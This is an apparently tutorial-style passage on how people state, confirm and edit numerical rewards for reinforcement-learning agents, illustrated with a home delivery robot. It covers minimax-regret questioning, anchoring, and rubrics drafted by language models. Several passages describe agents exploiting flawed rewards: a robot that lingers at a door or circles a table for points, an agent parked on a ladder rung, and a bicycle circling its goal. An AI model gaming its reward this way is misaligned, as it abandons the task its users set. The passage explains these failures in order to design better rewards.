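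The obvious remedy is to ask again and average the answers. If the owner's answers scatter around −40 with a standard deviation of 20, the average of four independent answers has a standard deviation of 10. The robot should leave time between the questions so that she doesn't just repeat the number she remembers. *Rate it again* (2009) finds that a second rating of an old film sometimes improves recommendations more than a first rating of a new one. Even without averaging, repeated answers show how far to trust a single one.

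Liu and colleagues added random errors to the scores that their program gave a simulated robot on a scale from 0 to 10. Errors with a standard deviation of about 0.63 made training only slightly worse. At 0.89, their method of relying more on large score differences than on small ones still helped with pressing a button, but gave no extra benefit in a simpler running task. These larger errors were 9 per cent of the scale, while the film raters' errors were 10 to 14 per cent of theirs by the rough calculation above, so real people may well make larger errors than the program did.

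### One person's 7 is another's 5

Suppose the owner and her husband have identical preferences and both rate deliveries from 1 to 10. She gives a perfect delivery 9 and a slightly late one 7, while he gives them 6 and 5. If she rates the morning deliveries and he rates the evening ones, a slightly late morning delivery scores higher than a perfect evening delivery. The robot may conclude that the household dislikes parcels in the evening.

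One person's scale can also shift depending on the runs she has already seen. A run that breaks one vase looks terrible after ten perfect runs but respectable after a run that broke five. If the owner gives the lowest score, 1, to the first run that breaks a vase, she must also give a 1 to a later run that breaks five, and the robot learns that the two are equally bad.

In their survey of the standard way to train chatbots on human judgements, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) warn that numerical rewards from people "can be poorly calibrated". They explain that annotators often don't know how to turn success into a number, that doing so takes more mental effort than making a comparison, that annotators are less consistent with one another, and that the order of the examples affects the scores. They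 also acknowledge that numbers express much more than comparisons do.

They add that ratings from a short list, such as "very bad" to "very good", can reverse the true ranking. In the delivery robot example, the owner gives 5 to a punctual delivery, 4 to one that is three minutes late and 1 to a punctual delivery that breaks a vase. On one route the robot is always three minutes late, so the average rating is 4. On another it is always punctual but breaks a vase one time in ten, so the average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. By the owner's real rewards, the late route is worth 7 and the risky one 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. She ranked the three outcomes correctly, but the robot chose the wrong route because it treated the steps between ratings as equal.

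Later evidence supports part of this warning. People who rated the similarity of chatbot responses gave ratings close to their own earlier ones but often far from one another's. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.61 for similarity of form, 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* also reports rank correlations, which are unaffected when one rater simply gives consistently lower marks than another. The rank correlation was 0.69 for form but 0.45 for meaning, so the raters disagreed about which responses were more alike, not just about what number to give them.

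Statistical correction, which a later section covers, can therefore deal with a husband who gives low numbers but not with one who has a different idea of a good delivery. People also disagree when they make comparisons, and Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63 to 77 per cent from three language-model projects. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers reported needing little extra time, which suggests that supplying a number can take only modest effort when the person has already made the comparison.

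Describing the end points helps with differences in scale use because people no longer decide for themselves what the ends mean. If both spouses know that 0 is a broken vase with no delivery and 100 is a punctual delivery, her 76 and his 76 are more likely to mean the same thing. The robot can also show a few very good and very bad runs before it asks for any scores, so that nobody gives the lowest scores too early. Keeping earlier scores on the screen, as Liu and colleagues did, should also help people use the scale consistently, although a visible score can pull the next answer towards it.

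### Counting the same benefit twice

The owner watches the robot reach the study door with a parcel in its tray, and she types 8. The reward at the door is 0. Her 8 is an estimate of the long-term value, since a delivery nearly always follows. But the robot stores it as a reward and then adds 10 for the delivery itself, so one delivery counts for 18.

The extra 8 points for reaching the door distort the robot's decisions even if it always completes its deliveries. A parcel that is certain to arrive 15 minutes late is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the robot should leave it. With the extra 8, the total is 3, and the robot sets off. If it can back away from the door and return, it can earn 80 points from ten visits without delivering anything.

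*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small amount of this confusion can lead to the worst possible result, although it rewards the robot for doing what a person would do on the way to the goal. The paper's example has three situations, which for the delivery robot would be waiting for a parcel, standing at the study door with one, and handing it over. Suppose the robot waits 100 minutes on average for a parcel. It loses 1 point for each minute it stands in the doorway, because it blocks the way, and gains 10 for each delivery.

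The best plan is to hand over each parcel at once. A full round takes about 102 minutes and earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, or 0.09 a minute. The worst plan is to stay in the doorway forever, which earns −1 a minute. Suppose the owner assigns the doorway 0.5 instead of −1 because the robot is so close to making a delivery. A full round then earns 10.5 points in 102 minutes, or about 0.1 a minute, while standing still earns 0.5 a minute, so the robot stays in the doorway with the parcel.

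Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion with a number β between 0 and 1:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × long-term value

The unit and zero point of the learned reward can be chosen freely. Because the task never ends, long-term value here means the expected total by which future rewards exceed their long-run average. With the numbers above, the robot gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.11. If a delivery were worth 100 points, 0.02 would be barely enough.

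Their theorem generalises the pattern by showing that, however small β is, the robot gets the worst possible result if the big reward is large enough and rare enough. But a small confusion isn't ruinous in every task. At β = 0.05, the robot that earns 10 points per delivery would still deliver its parcels. The danger arises when the robot can't collect the big reward often and can also stay as long as it likes in an unrewarding situation that normally leads to it. Marklund and colleagues expect many real tasks to meet both conditions, but they prove the result only for their three-situation example.

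Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned rewards were high on that rung because the ladder leads to the key, and the agent could stay on it indefinitely.

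The confusion between reward and long-term value also gets into rewards learned from comparisons. People who compare two short clips tend to prefer the one that ends in a promising place. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give the example of a robot looking for treasure. Neither clip reaches the treasure, so both have a total reward of 0, but a person will choose the one that moves towards it. Most fitting programs are built on the assumption that the person added up only the rewards inside each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if each clip is a single step and the comparisons connect all the situations, such a program learns exactly the long-term value instead of the reward. Longer clips give a mixture of the two.

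The proof is about choices, but a person who reasons the same way when asked for a number will report a mixture of the rewards inside the clip and the value of the place where it ends. One remedy is to fit a separate function for each, both at the same time, as Van Roy suggests for choices. The designer can also avoid the problem by asking about finished outcomes, because an owner has much less to anticipate when judging a parcel on the desk or a broken vase than when judging a robot halfway down the hall.

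A different remedy is to stop adding up people's numbers, on the reasoning that a trainer already has the long-term consequences in mind when she judges an action. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) uses this method. A TAMER agent learns to predict the number a person would give to each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction, ignoring any numbers it might receive later. A robot at the study door would compare "hand over the parcel" with "back away" and hand it over, without planning to collect 8 points for a second visit. The drawback is that the robot depends on its owner's foresight. If she doesn't know its braking distance, she may give high marks for rolling fast towards the shelf of vases.

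### Points as encouragement and guidance

People who train a learner in real time often use the reward numbers to teach. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people trained a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could move around a kitchen and pick up, put down and use objects. Trainers could send it any number from −1 to 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse up or down. They could click on an object first to mark the number as being about that object, but the learning program did not use this information and applied every number to the situation as a whole.

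The instructions said that the messages were feedback, which should concern what Sophie had just done, but many trainers used them to suggest what she should do next. For eight trainers, fewer than half of the object messages were about the last object she had used. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 trainers praised an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing the shelf, which made sense only as a hint to pick it up. The program could not interpret praise as a hint, so if Sophie had just put down the flour when a trainer praised the bowl, the program credited the praise to that action.

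On average, 69.8 per cent of the numbers were positive. Most trainers gave more praise than blame even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting things wrong, so her progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that some trainers wanted to motivate her, and several trainers said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from positive messages. Trainers may also have given up on negative numbers because Sophie didn't visibly react to them, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

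The trainers also gave messages more often as the session went on. They averaged about 0.77 messages per action overall, and the rate rose during the first three quarters, apparently because they saw that their messages worked. A program that adds up the messages could assign late steps higher values than early ones only because they received more praise. All but one of the trainers still taught the task successfully, so these habits don't always ruin the result.

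Generous rewards cause problems when the learner can repeat the behaviour that earned them. Suppose the owner gives the robot a point for every metre it moves closer to the study and nothing when it moves away. One lap of a round table in the hall takes the robot four metres closer and four metres further away, so each lap earns 4 points, and the robot can keep earning points by circling the table. Marklund and colleagues recall a similar case, in which programmers rewarded a simulated bicycle for getting closer to a goal and it learned to ride around the goal without ever arriving.

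The robot gains no points by looping if the owner takes away a point for every metre in the wrong direction, because each lap then adds up to 0. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out the general rule in 1999. Every situation gets a progress score, and the extra points for a move equal the discount factor γ times the score after the move, minus the score before it. These extra points do not change the ranking of the robot's plans. A program can follow this rule easily, but a person who prefers praising to scolding will find it hard.

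Marklund and colleagues report that Ho and colleagues (2015) found people scoring how good an action was compared with the best one available, instead of its immediate reward. A program that treated those scores as rewards could learn to stay in places that had no reward. In principle, adding up such scores still leads to the best behaviour if the best action always gets exactly 0 and every worse action gets a penalty equal to what it loses in the long run. But when Knox and colleagues (2024) tested learned scores that only approximated these penalties, the agents did poorly.

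*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) notes that a person's response always comes some time after the action and may refer to a single moment or to everything the learner has done so far. Asking about a recorded run with a marked beginning and end removes most of this ambiguity.

The simplest remedy for hints is to give people a separate way to enter them. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe systems in which the person points to an object on the screen and the agent then tries the actions that involve it. They cite evidence that this kind of guidance is the most natural and efficient way for people to help a learner explore. Thomaz and colleagues also proposed giving Sophie an undo action so that she could visibly respond to a negative number. Neither change requires people to stop teaching, which might be difficult. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues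 (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them.

### Changing the question and training the person

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to bring people's answers closer to what a learning program assumes. Their subjects watched pairs of short paths in a delivery game and chose between them, rather than supplying numbers. The results still bear on number questions because the experiments tested whether people can, with help, distinguish rewards from good decisions.

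In the game, a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The subjects learned these rules first, so the experimenters knew the true reward of every path. A person can judge a path by the points it collects or by how far each move falls short of the best move available. These two standards often conflict. For example, a path that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination may collect more points than one that heads straight for the destination but hasn't reached it yet.

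The experiments steered some subjects towards counting points and others towards judging decisions, and compared each group with people who weren't steered either way. One experiment displayed the relevant total beside each path, and another taught people to calculate it. A third changed only the question, from the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

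| Help | Standard | Did the choices move towards it? | Did the program learn better rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals on the screen | Points | Yes | Yes |
| Totals on the screen | Decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Points | Yes | No |
| Training, same game | Decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Training, different game | Points | Yes | Yes |
| Training, different game | Decisions | No | Yes |
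| New wording | Points | Slightly | Yes |
| New wording | Decisions | No clear change | Yes |

Displaying the totals worked well, but a designer who could calculate them would already know the rewards and wouldn't need to ask. Training is more practical, and it had a clear effect when people learned and answered in the same game. When they moved to a new game with different rewards, training to count points still worked, but training to judge decisions did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because working out the best move is hard and the subjects trained to judge decisions reported more trouble staying focused.

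Another possible reason is that people naturally judge decisions. Without any help, people's choices in the new game already fitted the decision standard better than the trained group's choices fitted the points standard. If so, training has little to add for the decision standard, and an owner who must put a number on a single step will probably need help ignoring what comes next.

Rewording the question takes little effort, and the phrase "immediate outcomes" moved people slightly towards counting points. But rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the experimenters asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the points collected and where the vehicle ended up. Its clearest effect was that people judged decisions instead. The training and wording groups had only nine or ten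 people each, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

For a number question, the equivalent wording would tell the owner to ignore the future: "Suppose the robot stopped here for good. How many points would this moment be worth?" The accurate answer at the study door is 0. The robot could then ask separately how likely a delivery is to follow, so she can record the thought that made her type 8. A few practice questions with known answers would show whether she understands the difference. These are reasonable extensions of the results on choices, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test them.

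The feedback people give also depends on what else is on the screen. Li and colleagues had 51 people train agents to play Tetris by pressing one key for praise and another for blame. Some trainers saw a bar chart of how uncertain the agent was about its moves, some saw a chart of its scores in past and current games, and the rest saw only the game. Both charts made people train for longer and give more feedback. Agents trained with the score chart played better than those trained with no chart, but agents trained with the uncertainty chart played worse, even though they received the most feedback.

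## Asking a person to confirm a proposed number

If the robot proposes the number, its owner no longer has to come up with one. She can reject −90 as far too harsh for a broken vase even if she would struggle to choose between −35 and −45. But the robot now has to decide which reward to ask about and which number to propose, and it needs a rule for what to conclude when she says no, says she isn't sure, or leaves the number as it is.

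### Halving the interval

The simplest procedure uses threshold questions. For each unknown reward, the robot stores an interval containing every value that fits the answers so far. It proposes the midpoint, keeps the half that fits the answer, and repeats.

Suppose the robot knows only that the penalty for a broken vase is between 0 and 100 points. The owner's real penalty is 40.

| Question | Her answer | Remaining interval | Width |
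|---|---|---|---|
| Is the penalty 50 or less? | Yes | 0 to 50 | 50 |
| Is it 25 or less? | No | 25 to 50 | 25 |
| Is it 37.5 or less? | No | 37.5 to 50 | 12.5 |
| Is it 43.75 or less? | Yes | 37.5 to 43.75 | 6.25 |

After k questions the width is 100 ÷ 2^k, so she would have to answer seven questions to narrow it below one point. If the robot stops after four and uses the midpoint, its estimate is off by at most 3.125 points.

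This works only if the true value lies inside the starting interval. An owner whose penalty was 150 would answer no four times, and the robot would place her penalty between 93.75 and 100. When every answer points to the same end of the interval, the robot should suspect that the interval was too narrow.

A wrong answer also has a lasting effect. If the owner says yes to 25 by mistake, the robot rules out her real penalty. Even if her later answers are all accurate, they can only move its estimate up towards 25.

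### When the robot can stop

The robot may not need to know the penalty to within 6.25 points. Suppose again that it can arrive on time with a 5 per cent risk of breaking a vase, or three minutes late with no risk. It knows that it loses 1 point for each minute it is late.

| Penalty for a broken vase | Value of the risky route | Value of the slow route | Loss from choosing risky | Loss from choosing slow |
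|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 60 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The losses in the last two columns are regrets. Let V(π, r) be the long-term value of a plan π when the reward function is r, and let C be the set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. Then

regret: R(π, r) = [max over π′ of V(π′, r)] − V(π, r)

maximum regret: MR(π) = max over r in C of R(π, r)

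minimax regret: MMR = min over π of MR(π)

Regret is what the owner loses because the robot follows π instead of the best plan for r. The maximum regret of π is the most she could lose, given the robot's information about r. To find the minimax regret, the robot computes the maximum regret of every plan and takes the smallest.

Before any questions, the risky route has a maximum regret of 2 and the slow route a maximum regret of 3. If the robot has to pick one of them, it picks the risky route, and the minimax regret is 2. (It could reduce this to 1.2 by choosing at random and taking the risky route 60 per cent of the time.)

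When the owner says the penalty is 50 or less, the risky route is worth at least 7.5, so it beats the slow route whatever the exact penalty. Its maximum regret is now 0. The robot can stop after one question, although the interval is still 50 points wide.

A more cautious robot could pick the plan with the best worst case. It would start with the slow route, which is always worth 7, because the risky route might be worth only 5. Regan and Boutilier (2010) argue in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* that this criterion leads to overly conservative plans. Regret is also more useful for deciding whether to ask another question, because it measures how much the robot could still gain by learning more.

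The midpoint isn't always the best number to propose. If the owner had said the penalty was more than 50, the robot still wouldn't have known which route was better, because the routes are equally good at 60. If it had asked about 60 instead, either answer would have settled the choice. Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, applied this idea to standard gambles. Their program searches all possible gamble probabilities for the one whose answer should improve the decision most, rather than always halving the interval. They show that this search is efficient if the program looks only one question ahead.

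Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, describe the whole process as a loop. The system computes the plan with the smallest maximum regret, asks a question, removes the reward functions that don't fit the answer, and computes the plan again. It stops when the minimax regret falls below a level the designer chose as acceptable.

### Choosing which reward to ask about

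When many rewards are unknown, the system also needs a rule for choosing which one to ask about. Regan and Boutilier compared two such rules in 2009. With the first, *halve the largest gap*, the system asks about the reward with the widest interval. The second, *current solution*, also takes into account how much each reward matters to the plans still under consideration.

The current-solution rule looks at two plans. The current plan is the one with the smallest maximum regret. Its rival is the plan that would beat it by most if the rewards turned out as badly as possible for the current plan. For each situation s, the system calculates

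score(s) = width of the interval for r(s) × max(f(s), g(s))

where f(s) is how often the current plan is expected to visit the situation and g(s) is how often its rival is. As with long-term value, later visits count for less when the discount factor is below 1. The system asks about the situation with the highest score and proposes the midpoint of its interval.

Suppose the delivery robot is now unsure about three penalties: 0 to 100 points for a broken vase, 0 to 2 for a minute of lateness, and 0 to 400 for scratching the piano. The risky route breaks 0.05 vases per delivery on average, the slow route takes three extra minutes, and neither goes near the piano. The scores are 100 × 0.05 = 5 for the vase, 2 × 3 = 6 for lateness, and 400 × 0 = 0 for the piano. Under the current-solution rule, the robot therefore asks about lateness, although that interval is the narrowest. If the robot instead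 halved the largest gap, it would start with the piano, and none of the answers about the piano would help it choose a route.

Both rules come from earlier work by Boutilier, Poupart and Schuurmans on helping people choose products, which used only yes-or-no threshold questions. The researchers proved that one of their methods reduces regret quickly, but heuristics without such a strong guarantee did better in practice.

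Regan and Boutilier's experiments also favoured the current-solution rule. In problems with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably best plan after fewer than 100 questions on average, with 67.8 per cent of the initial uncertainty about the rewards still unresolved. It concentrated on the rewards that could change the plan and left many of the others uncertain. Spreading 100 questions evenly, two to each reward, would instead have cut every interval to a quarter of its original width.

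In a larger task with 900 unknown rewards, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, so at least 700 of the rewards never came up in a question. These results show that a planner may need few answers when all of them are right. A program gave the answers from known rewards and never made a mistake, so the experiments don't show how well the rules work when a person makes mistakes.

Computing minimax regret is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every large problem. Regan and Boutilier reduce the work by considering only plans that would be best for at least one of the remaining reward functions. The number of these plans depends far more on the number of unknown reward values than on the number of situations. In problems with 64 situations, the number of plans rose from about 2 with two unknown values to about 6,100 with eight, and the time to find them rose from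 one second to 22 hours.

Their later method uses a sample of these plans. About 500 were enough to bring the approximation error below 1 per cent of its starting value. The system can find them before it asks the person anything, and each answer then lets it drop some plans and add better ones.

### Are threshold questions easy to answer?

Regan and Boutilier chose threshold questions because saying yes or no should be less demanding than giving an exact number. They also noted that such a question can be turned into a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. To ask whether an outcome is worth at least b, the robot offers it against a gamble in which the chance of the best outcome is

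p = (b − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

Suppose the robot has to find out whether a parcel that comes twelve minutes late is worth at least 0. The extremes are 10 and −40, as in the earlier gambles, so p is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. The owner prefers the gamble with this p to the late parcel, so the robot concludes that the parcel is worth less than 0.

Gilbert and colleagues write in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* that threshold questions "can be cognitively difficult to answer", and they ask people to compare bundles of rewards instead. The robot might ask whether its owner would rather have one punctual delivery and one broken vase, or two deliveries that are each twenty minutes late. She would choose the late deliveries, because they are worth −20 to her in total and the other bundle is worth −30. She can answer without knowing what a point is. *Minimax regret based elicitation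 of generalized additive utilities* (2012) likewise treats comparisons as generally easier and quicker to answer than threshold questions, and more likely to be answered accurately.

Regan and Boutilier say that threshold questions are easier than questions that ask for a number, while Gilbert and colleagues say that they are harder than comparisons. Both could be right, because they are comparing threshold questions with different things, but neither group measured how hard people found the questions.

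Hui and Boutilier (2012), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, studied how much people valued a PowerPoint toolbar that suggests font styles. They compared 18 combinations of suggestion quality, number of icons and task difficulty, setting the value of the best at 1 and the worst at 0. They asked people threshold questions in the form of gambles, proposing the midpoint of an interval each time, until every interval was at most 0.1 wide.

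Thirteen people answered from descriptions and screenshots. This took about half an hour and didn't seem to tire them, but they sometimes contradicted their earlier answers. The questions were also hard to explain, because people had to imagine repeatedly using an unpredictable mixture of good and bad toolbars.

Another eight people tried both options before each answer, in ten tasks with the mixture and ten with the fixed toolbar. They needed less explanation, but the sessions took two hours in total and tired them out. The average values differed significantly between the two groups, so the way the researchers presented the gambles affected the answers. Hui and Boutilier believe the hands-on group's answers were closer to what people really wanted, but acknowledge that the experiment couldn't show this.

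They also tried a compromise in which eight people had a training session, answered five questions hands-on, and then answered the rest from descriptions. This took an hour, and the average values moved towards those of the hands-on group. A delivery robot could do something similar by letting its owner watch a few simulated weeks of deliveries on each route before asking her about the risk to her vases.

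Hui and Boutilier point out that threshold questions also get harder as the interval shrinks. An owner whose penalty is 40 can easily tell that it is less than 90, but she may hesitate when asked whether it is less than 43.75. If the robot stops asking once regret is low enough, it avoids many of the hardest questions.

### What "no" and "not sure" mean

A "no" to a match question rules out only the narrow range the robot proposed. If the owner says the penalty for a broken vase isn't between 45 and 55, the penalty could still be anywhere from 0 to 45 or from 55 to 100.

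The gap in the middle also causes a technical problem. Regan and Boutilier assume that the remaining reward functions form a convex set, so if two reward functions are possible, everything between them is too. A no to a match question violates this assumption, because penalties of 40 and 60 are still possible but 50 isn't. To keep using their method, the robot would have to treat the two pieces as separate cases or fill in the gap, and filling it in would discard the person's answer.

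The simple remedy is to ask whether the real penalty is higher or lower. If the owner says it is lower, the interval becomes 0 to 45, which is slightly narrower than a threshold question at 50 would have left it.

Match questions are more useful at the end, as a check. After the four threshold questions above, the robot has narrowed the penalty to between 37.5 and 43.75. It can then ask whether the penalty is within 5 of 40. If the owner says no, at least one of her answers must be wrong, and the robot should go back over them.

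She may also say that she isn't sure. Suppose the robot asks whether the penalty is 37.5 or less, and she hesitates because 37.5 seems about right. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) represents this kind of answer as a band around the point of indifference. If a person sees no difference between options A and B, the method assumes that

|u(A) − u(B)| ≤ ε

where u is how much she values each option and ε is a small allowance. Applied to the vase with ε = 5, her answer would put the penalty between 32.5 and 42.5. That is a width of 10 points, while the plain no in the table left 12.5. Hui and Boutilier used indifferent answers in a similar way. When one user had no preference between a toolbar and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the best one, they took 0.8 as its value.

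Gilbert and colleagues do not offer such an answer, so a person who is indifferent picks either option. This does little harm if she is close to indifferent. For example, if the owner says yes to 37.5, her real penalty of 40 falls outside the remaining interval, but only by 2.5 points.

However, the band is a mistake if she said "not sure" because she has never thought about what a vase is worth or didn't understand the question. The robot would then shrink the interval without evidence. It should offer "about the same" and "I can't tell" as separate answers, and leave the interval unchanged if she chooses "I can't tell".

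*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* also allows for mistakes in definite answers. If a person says she prefers A to B, the method allows for the possibility that A might be worse than B by up to ε. With an ε of 5 points, a mistaken yes to "25 or less" would leave every penalty up to 30 in the interval but still exclude 40. A larger ε would have kept 40, but every answer would then narrow the interval less.

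Surveys of what people would pay for something often ask only two threshold questions, with the second amount depending on the first answer. Economists call this design double-bounded. For the vase, the robot would ask about 50, then about 25 if the owner said yes or 75 if she said no. Her two answers would place the penalty in one of four 25-point intervals. The design assumes that the first question doesn't affect how she answers the second, but her second answer may be biased towards the first number.

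### A number left as it is

When the owner leaves −50 unchanged in an accept-or-edit question, the robot can't tell whether she agrees with the number, thinks it is close enough, or hasn't looked at it.

A figure that is close enough today can lead the robot to the wrong choice later. The robot takes the risky route over the slow one at any penalty below 60. It therefore does what the owner wants even though the record shows −50 instead of her real −40, and she has no reason to correct the number. Then she moves a vase, and the risk rises from 5 to 7 per cent. The risky route now has an expected loss of 0.07 × 40 = 2.8 points by her real penalty, less than the 3 points for the delay. By the recorded penalty the expected loss is 3.5 points, so the robot takes the slow route against her wishes.

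The more often the person checks the robot's proposals, the more the robot should trust a number she leaves unedited. Suppose that half of the proposals are close enough and that she corrects every bad one she checks. If she checks 80 per cent of them, then out of 100 proposals she leaves 60 unchanged, of which 50 are good and 10 are bad. An unedited number is then close enough 83 per cent of the time. If she checks only 20 per cent, she leaves 90 unchanged and only 56 per cent of those are close enough, which is little better than the 50 per cent before the robot asked.

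The robot could estimate how often she checks by occasionally proposing something absurd, such as a reward of 50 points for breaking a vase, as long as it never acts on the figure. It can also require a definite response. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) does this for criteria that experts wrote to grade language models on office documents. A language model flags possible faults, and an expert must then keep, modify, split, merge or delete each flagged criterion. Choosing "keep" records the expert's decision that the flag was a false alarm. Criteria that the model doesn't flag can still pass through this step without anyone looking at them.

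### Rewards drafted by language models

Accept-or-edit questions have become more important because language models can now draft rewards in large numbers. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes a reward function as code and revises it based on how the trained agent behaves. People can take part without seeing any numbers. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Text2Reward, in which users watch the agent and say what it is doing badly, and the model rewrites the code. Because users are approving behaviour, they can miss a bad reward if it doesn't affect anything they see.

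In other projects, people edit the proposed numbers. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses a large pretrained model to divide a task into stages and assign rewards to the events that move an agent from one stage to the next. For some tasks a person only checked the model's draft, but for one task a person kept the events and rescaled some of their rewards because the agent was getting stuck. Such an edit is meant to help the agent learn, so a designer shouldn't take the new number as a measure of how much the person values the event.

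People may be especially useful for setting trade-offs. In *PCGRLLM* (2025), which trains agents to build game levels, rewards written by people worked better than those written by language models when a level had to meet several conditions at once, but worse when the main requirement was spatial layout. *PCGRLLM* suggests having models draft the reward and people adjust its parameters.

*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) had a language model and a human expert separately tune the reward weights of the same racing agent over five rounds. The expert made larger changes per round than the model did, and the agent's performance shifted more sharply. A person approving a model's smaller adjustments one at a time would also need to see the total change since the start, because several acceptable adjustments can add up to an unacceptable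 change.

The best-documented edits are to grading criteria. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft criteria for judging repairs to 50 software bugs at Google. One developer edited each draft and explained the changes, and another reviewed them. The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts. The median edit equalled 14 per cent of the draft's length, and none needed a complete rewrite.

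Deletions were by far the most common edit. The developers removed something from 39 drafts and added something to only 3. Many of the deleted requirements were unnecessary, such as a demand that changes be minimal, and others would have rejected any repair that differed from the known solution. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model writes too much rather than too little. The developers may also have added so little because a missing criterion is harder to notice than a bad one on the page. Alice, for example, forgot about overnight flights when she was setting weights.

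The edits brought another language model's judgements of 115 repairs closer to people's. With the unedited criteria, the model accepted 66 per cent of the repairs that people considered valid, and with the edited criteria it accepted 93 per cent. Its agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.38 to 0.57. However, the people had also used the edited criteria, so some of the improvement may have come from both following the same instructions.

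Some procedures don't allow deletion. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), experts criticise a system's answers in their own words, and a language model uses their comments to revise an existing list of criteria. The model can keep a criterion, strengthen it or add a new one to fill a gap. An unnecessary criterion like those Google's developers often removed would therefore stay on the list.

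If a model rewrites criteria after a person has approved them, that person needs to approve them again. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) used a language model to add qualifications and examples to criteria that experts had written. Agreement between automatic and human grading fell by 15 to 20 per cent, probably because the additions changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis.

When there are thousands of criteria, developers may replace editing with a vote. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to draft criteria for grading simulated medical consultations. Three experts independently voted to keep or delete each criterion and could suggest wording changes. A criterion stayed if at least two voted to keep it. The final collection has more than 60,000 criteria, which implies at least 180,000 votes.

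The experts decided by vote which criteria belonged on the list, but each criterion also has an importance score, which serves as its reward weight. An expert who votes to keep "asks about chest pain" agrees that the question belongs in the consultation, and would vote the same way whether the criterion was worth 2 points or 10.

Models now draft these weights too. In *Rubricon* (2026), a model writes five candidate lists of criteria, and the program selects the one that best separates strong answers from weak ones. Each criterion has an importance label that determines its weight. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) derives weights for 89 behaviours from a language model's rankings of possible answers, although it notes that people could specify them directly. To find out whether people agree with weights like these, a developer has to show them the numbers and explain the trade-offs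 those numbers imply.

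## Errors people make when they confirm a number

Showing someone a proposed number can change the number she gives back. Suppose the delivery robot's owner would say 40 if it asked her for the penalty for a broken vase. If it proposes 60 and invites her to correct it, she may say 46. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. She may also accept the 60 because agreeing is easier or more polite than objecting, a habit that survey researchers call *yes-saying*. Either way, her answer partly reflects the robot's guess, but the robot can treat it as entirely her own opinion.

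### A model of the pull

Survey economists often describe anchoring as a weighted average:

stated value = (1 − a) × own value + a × proposed value

The number a measures how strongly the proposal pulls the person's answer toward it. At 0 the proposal has no effect, and at 1 the person repeats it. With a = 0.3, an owner whose real penalty is 40 answers 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 46 when the robot proposes 60, and 34 when it proposes 20. An edited number therefore lies between her own value and the robot's.

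Anchoring is less likely to distort a single yes-or-no answer, because it pulls the person's estimate toward the proposed number but never past it. If the robot asks whether the penalty is 60 or less, anchoring moves her estimate from 40 to 46, which is still below 60, so she correctly says yes. *Incentive compatibility and procedural invariance testing*, by Bateman, Day and colleagues, makes the same point about surveys of what people would pay, where anchoring on the first price should not change whether they accept it.

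She does become more likely to slip. Suppose her answers also contain a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the robot asks whether the penalty is 50 or less. Without anchoring, her 40 is 10 points below the proposal and she answers wrongly about 16 per cent of the time. With a = 0.3, she has 43 in mind, only 7 points below, and answers wrongly about 24 per cent of the time. The gap has shrunk by a factor of 1 − a while the error has stayed the same size, which is equivalent to multiplying the error by 1/(1 − a), or 1.43. (This assumes that the error arises as she answers. If her own value was already uncertain before she saw the proposal, the pull shrinks that uncertainty along with the gap, and she makes no extra mistakes.)

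Match questions become less strict. If an owner says yes whenever the number in her head is within 5 points of the proposal, then at a = 0.3 she will say yes whenever her real value is within about 7 points of it (5 ÷ 0.7).

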